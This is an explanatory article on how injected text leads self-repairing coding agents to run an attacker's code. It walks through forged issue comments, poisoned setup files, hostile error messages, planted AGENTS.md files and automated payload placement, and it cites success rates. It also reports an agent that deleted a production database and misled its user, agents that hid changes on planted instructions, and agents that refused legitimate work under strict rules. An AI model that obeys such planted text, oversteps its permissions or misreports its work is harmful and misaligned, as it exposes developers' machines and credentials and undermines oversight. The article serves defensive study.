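# Unexpected code execution in self-repairing agents: how injected text leads to remote code execution

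## What is a self-repairing agent, and what does it run without review?

A self-repairing agent, also called an automated program repair agent, is a language model with tools that finds, edits and reruns failing code on its own. A programmer gives it a failing test or a bug report. The agent reads the failure, makes a change, runs the result and reads the new output, repeating this repair loop until the tests pass or it gives up. It has to run code to find out whether the fix works. This creates a security problem because outsiders write much of what the agent reads, and whatever it runs has the privileges of the machine it works on.

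The model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that passes it text, carries out its requests and enforces permissions. To act, the model emits a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness usually hands commands to a shell, the program that takes a typed line and starts other programs. Each running program is a process, and it inherits the privileges of the account that started it. On a developer's laptop, those privileges commonly include access to the source code, the SSH keys used to log in to other servers, the cloud credentials and the network. Unless someone has set up a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), the operating system treats the agent's commands like the developer's own.

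### One failing test, step by step

For example, a developer has just downloaded a small Python project that calculates invoice due dates. One of its forty tests fails because an invoice dated 29 February gets the wrong due date. The developer opens an agent in the project's folder and asks for a fix.

1. The agent runs the test suite to see the failure, and the first process starts. The test runner loads the project's code, the test files and any configuration script lying beside them, so a great deal of code runs in order to look at one error. The project's maintainers presumably read it at some point. The developer hasn't.
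2. It searches for the function that the error message names and opens two files. A search program starts, but it only reads, and none of the project's code runs.
3. It writes a reproduction script, a dozen lines that call the function with the awkward date, and runs it. This code is seconds old. Nobody has looked at it unless the harness stopped to show it.
4. It edits the function. Saving a file normally starts nothing.
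5. The edit relies on a date library that the machine lacks, so the agent has the package installer fetch it. The installer is a process. Some packages also carry setup scripts that run during installation, and the rest of a package's code runs once the project imports it. Strangers wrote all of this, and the developer has read none of it.
6. It runs the tests again. The edit now runs for the first time, together with the new library, and only the model has "seen" the edit.
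7. Two tests fail where one failed before. The agent reads the output and goes back to searching and editing. On the third round everything passes.
8. It submits the patch for merging. A continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests code automatically whenever a repository changes, runs the whole suite again on a machine of its own, the runner. Many projects let the service start at once, before a reviewer has opened the patch. Code that runs only after the agent's session, for example once someone has merged the patch, is a case of deferred execution.

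So in the first round alone, the agent made four runs of code that the developer had not read: the original tests, the script, the installation and the second test run. A developer would naturally review the finished patch, but by then every line of it has already run.

Many harnesses can pause and ask before each command, but developers can switch that off. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds the choice understandable, since automation is what makes the tools productive. Even with the pause on, the person approves a command but seldom reviews the code it runs. A request to run the tests, for example, doesn't show the configuration script that the test runner will load. Install scripts can also run unreviewed. A developer at a terminal might notice a suspicious one in the output, as *package security problems for ai agents*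 (2026) points out, but an agent fixing a broken build will not. The script runs with the agent's full permissions before anyone sees what happened.

Programmers routinely ran unread code before self-repairing agents existed, and few programmers read a library before installing it. With an agent, text it encounters while working can also determine which code runs next.

### Instructions and data in one stream

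A model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The harness builds this sequence by joining its own standing instructions, the developer's request, the contents of the files and the output of every command so far, and the model continues it. Harnesses mark where each part begins, but the marks are tokens too. AI companies also train their models to give a user's request more weight than a sentence in a file, which makes a model more likely to follow the request but doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues call the flaw architectural because no structural boundary separates trusted instructions from untrusted content.

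Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers largely dealt with it by sending the query and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. There is no settled way to do the same for a language model's input, and finding one is especially hard for a repair agent, because it has to use what it reads to decide what to do. An error message about a missing library, for example, is data that also serves, in practice, as an instruction to install the library.

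Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions, called injected instructions, in material that the agent reads during its work, rather than typing them in as the user's request. The payload is the code or command that the attacker wants to run, and it may be stored elsewhere. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) recounts an attack by the firm Positive Security on Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent. A routine task led the agent to a web page under the attacker's control, which contained an injected instruction to download and run a script, the payload. The script first ran inside a container, a walled-off environment on the same machine, then used a misconfiguration to break out onto the host. Auto-GPT's developers closed this escape route in 2023, with version 0.4.3.

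The outcome in that case was remote code execution (RCE), which means that someone with no account on a machine gets code of their choosing to run on it. "Remote" refers to the attacker's location, so the term applies even when the machine is a laptop and its owner started the agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who only posts comments on an issue, GitHub's name for a bug report or request. A developer somewhere else asks an agent to deal with the issue. The comments include a shell command that appears to solve the problem, and the agent runs it on the developer's machine. The paper confirms the weakness in three widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The attacker never connects to the laptop. The agent fetches the comment over an ordinary outgoing connection, so a firewall that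 blocks incoming traffic doesn't stop the attack.

The developer may not suspect that anything will run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports on an exploit from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, in which the victim asks an assistant to check a codebase for vulnerabilities. The victim believes this is a passive scan, but during it the assistant launches a malicious program that came with the code.

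These agents are useful because they try again, but this also helps attackers. Conventional malware follows a fixed script and may fail on a machine that its writer did not foresee. When Liu and colleagues planted an instruction to find cloud credentials, the assistant worked out the commands itself. It first scanned the entire disk, found this inefficient and narrowed the search to the home directory.

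### How the loop got out of the laboratory

Self-repair began as a way to get better answers from models. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin, Schärli and colleagues (2023) had models revise short programs after seeing what they did when run. The programs were answers to benchmark problems, and hardly anyone outside the experiment influenced what the model read.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to whole repositories. It gave a model an interface for searching, editing and running code, and the model resolved about one in eight of the real GitHub issues it was given, a rate now long out of date. The change of setting mattered more for security, because members of the public write GitHub issues and the agent ran whatever code the repository contained, though in that study it did so inside a container.

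By 2026, the loop had become a standard feature of commercial tools. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) lists Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot, Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor as agents that plan, execute and self-correct code, and includes bug fixing among the tasks they automate. Some of these agents work in a terminal or editor with the developer nearby. Others run inside CI, where a new issue or a failed build can start them with nobody watching. Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 agentic projects that OWASP tracks, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

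### What OWASP means by unexpected code execution

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its ranking of security risks in web applications. On 9 December 2025 OWASP (2025) published a counterpart for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and the fifth entry, ASI05, is Unexpected Code Execution. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines it on a slide marked as a release candidate: unsafe code generation, deserialization or shell execution "triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs". (Deserialization turns stored data back into live program objects, and can run code as a side effect.)

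That wording implies an attacker. A longer version of the entry, by the developer Velida in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, covers "unexpected or adversarial" execution, so it includes accidents too. The execution must lead to compromise of the host or container, persistence on the machine or escape from a sandbox. The summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* doesn't mention an attacker, only unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review.

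People who apply the category use different rules. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue with 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list, assigns ASI05 when the evidence shows that something ran where nothing should have been able to run, whether through a command, deserialized data or a sandbox escape, and regardless of who caused it. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes a way of tracing an agent's actions after the fact, is much stricter. It requires that the tool call contain dangerous execution beyond the tool's expected behavior, that the payload trace back to an untrusted source and not to the user's explicit authorization, and that the record show effects on the system.

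The looser definitions of "unexpected code execution" cover three quite different events: an agent making a mistake, installing a bad package, or following an attacker's text.

### A blunder, a bad package and a planted instruction

*OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (Berenstein, 2025) gives OWASP's example of a self-repairing agent that generates unreviewed shell commands to fix a build error and ends up deleting production data, either by accident or because someone manipulated it. The example doesn't specify which, although the cause determines what would have helped.

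Nobody manipulated the agent in the best-known real case. In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a service that builds and hosts software from plain-language requests, deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also recounts these events. Sotiropoulos traces the deletion to a maintenance task that the agent had made up. He describes the database in his slides as Replit's own, but press reports at the time placed it in the project of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin.

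Sources classify the incident differently. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05* says it fits the ASI05 pattern, whereas Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, list it under ASI10, Rogue Agents. Both can be right, and *The Agent Incident Registry* allows a record to have several codes for such cases. Either way, no attacker was involved. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (2025) studies such unprompted errors separately. It tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with five different models on ordinary setup and configuration tasks, and searched the recorded steps for insecure practices.

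An attacker who compromises a package never has to influence the agent's decisions. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks, was available for three hours on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Help Net Security puts the downloads during that time at nearly 47,000. A repair agent that updated its dependencies then would have installed the backdoor even though the update was a reasonable step, and so would a person. *package security problems for ai agents* draws on OWASP's scenarios to describe coding agents that automatically installed a poisoned release from npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI, exposing SSH keys and access tokens.

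Coding agents can run an untrusted package because a website's own guide points to it. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, a guide to the site for language models. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), researchers found 8,265 such files, 120 of which pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put up packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The chain of parent processes showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude and Codex. This is a package problem rather than a case of injected text, because the websites' owners wrote the text that led the agents to the packages, apparently in good faith, and an attacker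 would only have had to register the name.

The strict three-part rule sorts these events fairly well. The Replit incident doesn't meet the condition on origin, because the harmful command came from the model and not from an untrusted source. A routine update to a poisoned release arguably doesn't meet the first condition, because installing a known library is a normal request for the tool. The planted issue comment meets all three, because the command was abnormal, came from a stranger and ran code on the developer's machine. Some cases are mixed, such as when an injected instruction tells the agent to install the attacker's package. The payload then arrives in a package, but the attacker has also steered the agent into installing it.

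Backups and narrower permissions limit what an agent's mistake can destroy. Lockfiles, which record the exact package versions a project uses, keep out many bad releases, as long as the agent does not regenerate them during a repair. Narrower permissions also reduce the damage from an agent steered by an attacker, but an attacker who sees one comment fail can still post a different one.

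## How does an attacker's text enter the repair loop, and when does the agent obey it?

An attacker needs a repair agent to read a piece of text and then act on it. Getting the agent to read it is fairly easy, because an agent looking for the cause of a bug reads almost anything that might explain it, but whether the agent will act on the text is much harder to predict. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, set up a project whose error message recommended installing a suspicious package. Codex installed it in none of ten runs. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Codex, running the same model, a failing test and an error message that recommended a different untrusted package. Codex complied in 14 of 15 runs.

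Together, the two papers suggest that an agent acts on text that fits its task, as long as nothing else it has read contradicts that text. Who wrote the text seems to matter much less.

### The channels and who can write to them

Attackers can reach a repair agent through five channels, some far more open than others.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Why a repair agent acts on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
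| Issue text and comments | On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account | The issue is often the task itself, and the comments often contain a fix |
| Repository documentation and dependency lists | The maintainers, anyone whose change they accept, and the author of any project the developer downloads | They contain the steps for installing and running the code |
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The same people, plus any program that runs in the project's folder | The harness loads them as standing guidance |
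| Runtime feedback (error messages, test output, CI logs, service responses) | Whoever wrote the failing code or runs the service it calls | The agent's job is to make the error go away |
| Operations telemetry (logs and measurements from live systems) | Often anyone who can send the system a request | It may be the only record of what went wrong |

### Issue comments with a forged author

An attacker can use an issue to request an insecure fix or trigger a CI workflow, but the simplest method is to suggest a command. Agents have some protection against this. In a test by NVIDIA, the code editor Cursor blocked a command planted in a GitHub issue. The same agent then installed a malicious Python package from a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and the payload ran during installation. This test covered only one agent, but agents in larger experiments also tend to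 accept a dependency more readily than a bare command.

A careful developer might tell the agent to apply a fix only if it comes from a maintainer, someone who runs the project. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* explains how the issue-comment attack described earlier gets around this. When an agent fetches an issue, the tool returns a list of comments, each with an author, a role and a body. GitHub fills in the author and the role, so the attacker controls only the body. Inside it, the attacker imitates the end of one comment and the start of another, with a maintainer's name on the second and a command in its text. Conventional software would still read this as one comment, because the tool marks the attacker's punctuation as plain text. A language model sometimes reads the punctuation as structure and sees two comments. It then runs the command, which appears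 to meet the developer's condition.

The paper distinguishes agent data injection from ordinary instruction injection by how the model treats the attacker's text. The agent receives an instruction, trusted data (such as a comment's author field) and untrusted data (such as the comment's body), and the attacker can add text only to the untrusted data. In ordinary injection, the model responds roughly as though that text were part of the instruction. In agent data injection, it responds roughly as though the text were part of the trusted data, so the agent still does the user's task, but with false information about who said what.

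On benchmark questions about JSON data, such as who wrote the first comment, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google returned the attacker's false value in 31% to 43% of attempts. JSON is a common format for tool output. Punctuation that was plainly wrong for the format worked about as often as punctuation that was nearly right. The paper gives no success rate for the full attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three asked for approval before running the command, but the explanation they displayed repeated the false claim that a maintainer had suggested it, so a developer would probably have approved it.

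An attacker can also get the agent to obey by forging a record of the agent's own actions. In a pull request's description, the attacker can imitate the output of a code review that never happened. The fake output shows harmless code, and the agent then merges the malicious code that the pull request actually contains. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports, but the paper mentions no fix.

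Defences against ordinary injection do little against forged data. In simulated office tasks with GPT-5.2 and no added protection, a stock set of planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. Adding a random tag that the attacker can't guess to each field name reduced forged data's success rate to 28.7%. Strictly tracking the origin of every piece of data reduced it to zero, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

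### Documentation and dependency lists

An attacker doesn't need to write anything that looks like an attack, so planted instructions remain a problem despite the 0.2% figure. Bagmar and Saraf edited only the ordinary setup material of small Python projects, such as the README and the list of dependencies, then asked agents to read the files and install what the project needed. They tested nine combinations of harness and model across Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything, since a later warning may come too late.

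When a project's manifest, the file that declares its dependencies, contained a subtly misspelt package name, the agents caught it in all 270 runs. They did worse with names that could pass for an alternative spelling. Cursor, for example, installed packages with a missing or altered separator in 28 of 30 runs.

The agents were much worse at spotting a bad source. In one scenario, a line hidden in requirements.txt, a common Python dependency list, made the installer also search a package server controlled by the attacker. The agents missed it in 65 of 90 runs. Another scenario called for old versions of popular packages with published vulnerabilities, and every agent installed them in every run. (These versions aren't the attacker's code, but an attacker may be able to exploit their vulnerabilities later.) So the agents trusted the project's requirements file mainly on where to get packages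 and which versions to use.

This makes sense if agents look for contradictions. The correct name of a popular package appears many times in a model's training data, so a misspelling contradicts what the model learned. An extra server address doesn't contradict anything, because many companies run their own package servers. Bagmar and Saraf offer a similar guess, that security advisories are full of misspelt names while malicious uses of an extra server are rare.

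The agents often missed problems that they could identify when prompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted server in all ten runs of one test, then identified the problem in all ten when the user casually asked for a security review. Prompts telling Codex to examine package sources raised its detection of the hidden server from 0% to as much as 93%, but its detection of a vulnerable version stayed at 0%.

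Whether the agent caught an untrusted server depended on the harness as well as the model, and neither harness was always safer. With an identical project, Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted server on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught an untrusted server on the public internet in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code but 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, and the second to security advice in Copilot's standing instructions.

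### Error messages from a compromised service

Runtime feedback is the input channel that distinguishes repair agents from other agents. A repair agent that ignored its error messages would seldom fix anything, whereas an agent that summarises web pages can ignore every instruction in them with very little effect on its summaries.

Fu and colleagues studied a setup common in larger companies, where one team runs a backend service and another team's agent tests code against it. The backend team is entitled to report errors in its service but has no authority over the other team's files, keys or shell. In the study, the attacker controls the backend and puts instructions in its error responses. Fu and colleagues call this "direct" injection because the service sends the text live, but it is still indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, since the text doesn't come from the user.

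The experimenters built the same small to-do-list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust. They asked an agent to repair a failing integration test, which checks that separate components work together. The backend behaved normally until the agent triggered a particular failure, then returned an error with a supposed recovery step. The error messages were written as if they came from the testing software and as if this step were the only valid way to proceed.

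The ten attacks had goals such as sending away a private key, installing an untrusted package and deleting records of the agent's work. An attempt counted only if the agent carried out the action, not if it just described the action or printed the command. The keys were fake and the packages were local stand-ins.

Five models ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, with 15 trials for every combination of model, language and attack. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%), most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%) and least often against GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%). The untrusted package attack succeeded in all 300 of its trials. This result is probably the closest to remote code execution, though the paper also counted cases where the agent only added the package to the project's configuration.

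A second experiment kept the malicious text byte-for-byte identical and changed only where the agent found it. It covered three of the ten attacks, and the task always directed the agent to the text's location.

| Where the text appeared | Success with GPT-5.4-mini | Success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A debugging document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log connected with the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
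| The service's reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The gap is very large, which fits the idea that agents follow text that seems to belong to the current task. But the wording of the message may have exaggerated the gap, because a message about a failure that has just happened makes sense as a reply but reads oddly in a manual. An attacker using a manual would write text that sounded like one, as Bagmar and Saraf did, with much more success.

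The attack succeeded less often on commercial products than on the research harness. With the original messages, it succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code, both set up to act without human approval. Neither product changed file permissions or added the attacker's login key in these trials. When the experimenters reworded those two requests but kept the actions the same, between 33% and 47% of attempts succeeded, so the products had apparently been reacting in part to suspicious phrases.

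Unlike a planted document, a live service can also adapt to what the agent does. In one test, the backend requested network details, then more of them, and finally credentials, sending each request only after the agent had completed the last. All three models tested went through the whole sequence in every trial. In another test, the error message contained an instruction to retry up to a hundred times, and the successful attacks used about 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task. The research harness had no limit on steps, so a harness with one would have stopped this earlier. The agent could also pass the attack on by writing the malicious instruction into a new test file, where a fresh agent found it and did the same, for five agents in a row.

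A general warning about misleading tool output did little to stop the attacks, which still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A list of forbidden actions reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents also refused a lot of legitimate work. They completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of harmless tasks that resembled the attacks, such as installing a package the project really needed.

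These numbers come from one tiny application, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that the rates would hold in production. They tested only error responses from a backend, though they expect failing tests, CI output and deployment errors to work the same way, which seems plausible. The models were also small or roughly a year old. Stronger models may do better, as Opus 4.8 did when Bagmar and Saraf tested it in Claude Code.

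### Why Codex refused one package and installed the other

In Bagmar and Saraf's version of the attack, part of the project's code failed to load and raised an error that named a package to install. None of the nine combinations of harness and model installed the package in any of its ten runs. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex was one of the nine combinations, so neither the model nor the harness can explain why these results differ from CARI's.

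The agents' explanations mention two warning signs. The package was not in the README or the project's manifest, so the error message looked out of place. The package was also unnecessary, because the project already contained a module of the same name that did the job.

Some of these refusals are weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. In Codex, the project's own module often loaded successfully, so the error never appeared and there was nothing to refuse. When Codex did consider the package, it was right to object but gave a wrong reason. It said that no such package existed on PyPI, although Bagmar and Saraf describe it as a real, unrelated one.

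In CARI, the untrusted package was presumably missing from the project's manifest too, and the agents installed it anyway, so the first warning sign can't be the whole explanation. The second seems more important. Bagmar and Saraf's project worked without the suggested package, while in CARI the test kept failing and the only apparent way to make it pass was to follow the error message.

The tasks also differed. An agent setting up a project has a list of the right packages, so an extra one stands out, while an agent fixing a failing test expects to find something missing. CARI's messages were also worded more forcefully, with claims of an official origin and statements ruling out alternatives, whereas the import error was a single ordinary hint.

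Neither paper varied these factors one at a time. That would be fairly easy to do, for example by having CARI's backend return the plain import error, or by removing the working module from Bagmar and Saraf's project. Until someone runs such a test, the need for the package is the most likely explanation, but it's still a guess.

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program that checks a package's name, source and version before installation. It caught ten of the eleven kinds of attack they tested. It missed only the one delivered in an error message, because the recommended package was real and had nothing obviously wrong with it. Only the context revealed the attack, and the attacker had not altered the context here.

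### A README that backs up the error

An attacker who controls the whole project can make the context agree with the injected instruction. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems. Their project's setup notes include an initialisation command for users to run once before doing anything else. The package does not work until someone runs it, and the error message gives the same command. Much legitimate software works this way.

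The developer asks Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installs the dependencies, tries the program, gets the error and runs the command recommended in both the error and the notes. The command starts a script that fetches what looks like a configuration value from DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, where domain owners can also store short text. The script then runs that text as a command. This payload gives the attacker an interactive shell with the developer's privileges, while the developer sees two harmless lines of output.

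This attack lacks the two warning signs that protected the agents from the import error. The README supports the message, and the program won't start without the step. Reading every file wouldn't have revealed the payload, because it was never in the repository. The attacker can replace it at any time by editing the DNS entry. A careful reader could still have noticed that the script runs whatever it downloads, which is suspicious in any script.

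Hall and Engelbrecht describe a single successful demonstration and give no success rate. A human who followed the same notes would also have been compromised, so the weakness isn't unique to agents. But a human might have opened the script first, and the agent took every step without the developer having to look at any of them. 0DIN advises that agents show what a command will run, including anything a script downloads, and Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats this advice. That is hard to do in general, because the downloaded text can change between the check and the run.

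### Logs that strangers can write to

Injecting text through telemetry requires the least access. A web server's log typically records the URL each visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and a visitor can put almost any text in either. A stranger without an account can therefore write to the log by sending a request. If the request fails, it may appear among the entries a repair agent examines to find the cause of an outage. The agent has good reason to take these entries seriously because they are often its only record of what happened.

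The log condition in CARI is the nearest measurement, with success rates of 35.6% and 57.8%. Those rates are probably too high for a stranger's request, because CARI placed a complete message, relevant to the failure, in a log that the task told the agent to read. A stranger would have to fit the text into a field of limited length, among thousands of other lines, without knowing what problem the agent was working on. But a stranger can send the request as often as they like and can cause some of the errors that the agent is called in to investigate.

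### Instruction files and OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA

An attacker who can write an instruction file doesn't have to disguise the text as an error or a comment, because the harness already presents the file to the model as guidance. Backslash Security advises organisations that run coding agents unattended to treat these files like build scripts, by auditing them and not running an agent on a repository that someone else wrote.

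Skills pose a similar problem. They are installable packages of instructions and helper scripts that teach an agent a particular job, and the scripts' output also goes back to the model. For *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) built 91 tasks with malicious skills and 50 with harmless ones. In the failures they found most informative, the agent finished the user's task and treated the harmful side effects as a normal part of the procedure.

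Programs, including those the agent starts, can also write instruction files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test with a malicious Go library. A developer asks Codex, which is running in an isolated environment without internet access, to change the greeting in a tiny program from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". The build runs the library, which checks whether it is inside Codex and, if so, writes an AGENTS.md file. The file contains instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to mention it. Codex adds the delay, along with a comment telling AI summarisers not to mention it, and the pull request summary leaves it out.

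NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. NVIDIA says OpenAI concluded on 19 August that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that assessment fair.

It is fair for the build machine, because the attacker's library was already running code there and the instruction file gave the attacker no new access. It's also mostly fair for what happens later. If the library is part of the finished program, it will run wherever the program runs, and the attacker can put a delay, or something worse, in the library itself.

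The file does help the attacker in some narrower cases. The agent's change to the source code reaches the finished program even when the dependency is used only for building or testing. The change also remains if someone later finds and removes the bad library. It arrives in a pull request whose description matches what the developer asked for, so a busy reviewer may be less suspicious, although anyone who reads the changed lines will see the delay.

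A bigger problem with OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA is that an attacker doesn't always need a compromised dependency to write AGENTS.md. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports on research by the security company Novee into automated workflows in the vendors' own repositories, where attacks could begin with a single GitHub issue. In OpenAI's case, a writable AGENTS.md could carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of the workflow to the next. The reply concerned a different attack, so this doesn't show that it was wrong at the time, but its reasoning no longer covers every way an attacker's text can get in. OpenAI has since separated the stages in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Novee warned that other organisations whose workflows run an agent in several passes may still be vulnerable.

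## By what routes does a repair end in running the attacker's code?

After an agent accepts an attacker's text, it still has to do something that starts a process before the attacker's code can run. The obvious way is to run a command the text recommends. There are at least six other ways, and in most of them the agent either runs a command that any developer might type or runs no command at all.

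One ordinary failure can lead to six of the seven routes. Suppose every test in the invoice project stops with the same error, because one file imports a module of public holidays and Python can't find it. Such errors are common and have several innocent causes. The project may generate the module with a script that nobody has run, or the module may belong to a package that nobody has installed. The file may be in a folder that Python doesn't search, or the editor may be using the wrong copy of Python. Each cause has a normal fix, and an attacker can use each fix to run their own code.

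### A shell command

An attacker posts a comment on the issue claiming that a certain command generates the missing module. The agent requests the command, and the harness passes it to a shell once the developer or the harness's permission rules allow it. One line can start several programs, such as one that downloads a file and another that runs it.

Permission prompts and lists of forbidden commands work best here, because the dangerous request is in the command itself. Even so, the command may show little of what will run. In the 0DIN demonstration, the command only started the project's own setup script, and the payload arrived from DNS while the script was running.

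### Code that the agent writes and then tests

The agent could also write the missing module itself. This is a reasonable repair, since programmers often write a small stand-in when a dependency is unavailable. Suppose the planted comment includes forty lines of code, described as a compatibility module, with the payload near the end. The agent saves the code under the missing module's name and runs the tests. The test runner loads the invoice code, which imports the new module and so runs the payload.

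Importing a Python module executes its file from top to bottom, except for function bodies, which run only when called. A payload outside a function therefore runs on import, without any test calling it. Pytest, a widely used Python test runner, has to import a whole test file even when the agent asks for a single test from it.

Other languages have their own versions of this. A Go package can contain functions that run as soon as the program starts. A Rust project can contain a build script that runs before compilation, so an agent that only checks whether the code compiles may run some of it.

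Many developers let an agent edit project files and run the tests without asking, since approving both every few minutes would be tedious. Although each permission looks modest, together they let the agent run any code, because it can write that code into a file the tests load.

### Code that was already in the repository

Now suppose the holiday module exists, but in a folder of third-party code that Python doesn't search. The agent adds the folder to the search path, which is the correct fix. Python then loads the module for the first time and runs whatever code it contains. The attacker needs no injected instruction, because the failure leads the agent to the payload. But the attacker must first get code into the project, by publishing the project, having a change accepted or compromising something the project includes.

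In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) automated the search for good hiding places. They collected 136 harmless public repositories in nine programming languages and had a model write realistic tasks from the repositories' issues and commits. Their system, TrojanForge, then works in three stages.

1. It lets the target agent do the task on the clean repository and records the commands the agent runs. A model works out which functions, imports and configuration hooks those commands reach, since a payload anywhere else would probably never run.
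2. It tells a second agent that the repository contains malicious code and asks it to rank the reachable places by suspicion. TrojanForge chooses from the bottom of the ranking.
3. It plants a disguised payload there and runs the target agent on the task. If the agent notices, TrojanForge uses the agent's recorded reasoning to revise the disguise. Disguises that work go into a library for use on other repositories.

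The payloads sent out sensitive data, deleted files, altered security-related reference values or added a lasting backdoor to the project's code. A program checked whether each payload had taken effect, so the results don't depend on another model's rating. The table gives the share of repositories that TrojanForge poisoned.

| Harness and model | Data sent out | Files deleted | Values altered | Backdoor added | All four |
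| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's harness, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |

In the table's percentages, a repository counted as poisoned if any trial worked, and TrojanForge could try several times on each. It needed 3,855 trials to produce 384 poisoned repositories, or about ten trials for each one, so the success rate per trial was much lower than the table suggests. That may not hinder an attacker much, though, because they can test on their own copy of the agent and publish only the version that works.

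The rehearsal seems to matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues planted a payload at a random place with a single attempt at a disguise, it sent out data from DeepSeek's agent in 2.9% of repositories and deleted files in none. With the full system, the figures were 76.5% and 44.1%. Part of the difference is that the full system had more attempts. But two partial versions also did better than the random one. One chose locations carefully and used a fixed disguise, and the other chose locations at random and kept revising. Careful placement and repeated revision therefore both appear to help.

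Yang and colleagues then replayed the 384 poisoned repositories on other combinations of harness and model. Changing the model with the harness fixed moved the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness with the model fixed moved it by at most 9.1 points. Opus 4.8 was the most resistant of the four models compared, at 28% to 29% across harnesses. V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 stayed above 49% in every harness.

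They conclude that a developer should choose the model for its safety before choosing the harness. Bagmar and Saraf's results point the other way, since the harness made a large difference to whether the same model caught an untrusted package server. The two findings may be compatible. An installation command is an obvious place for the harness to pause, but a payload inside the project's own code runs during an ordinary test, which gives the harness nothing unusual to stop at. Detection then depends on whether the model reads the right file and understands it.

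A newer model didn't reliably help. GLM-5.3 roughly halved GLM-5.2's rate, to 28.4%, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than V4-Flash. Data-stealing repositories that had worked against Claude Code worked on the other three harnesses 78.6% of the time, but those made for the others worked on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time. All the replay figures come from repositories that had already worked against at least one agent, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a typical malicious repository.

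### A package that carries its own code

If the holiday module belongs to a package that isn't installed, the agent has to find out which package to install. In Python, a module's name needn't match the name of the package that supplies it, so an agent may look for a hint in the error message, the documentation or a comment. An attacker who controls the hint can name their own package. The agent then runs the installer, which downloads that package and all its dependencies.

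Some of that code may run during installation. A Python package that arrives as source code must be built, and its author writes the build instructions. npm packages can declare scripts that the installer runs before or after copying the files, although developers can turn these off. In either case, the installer runs this code with the same privileges as the agent.

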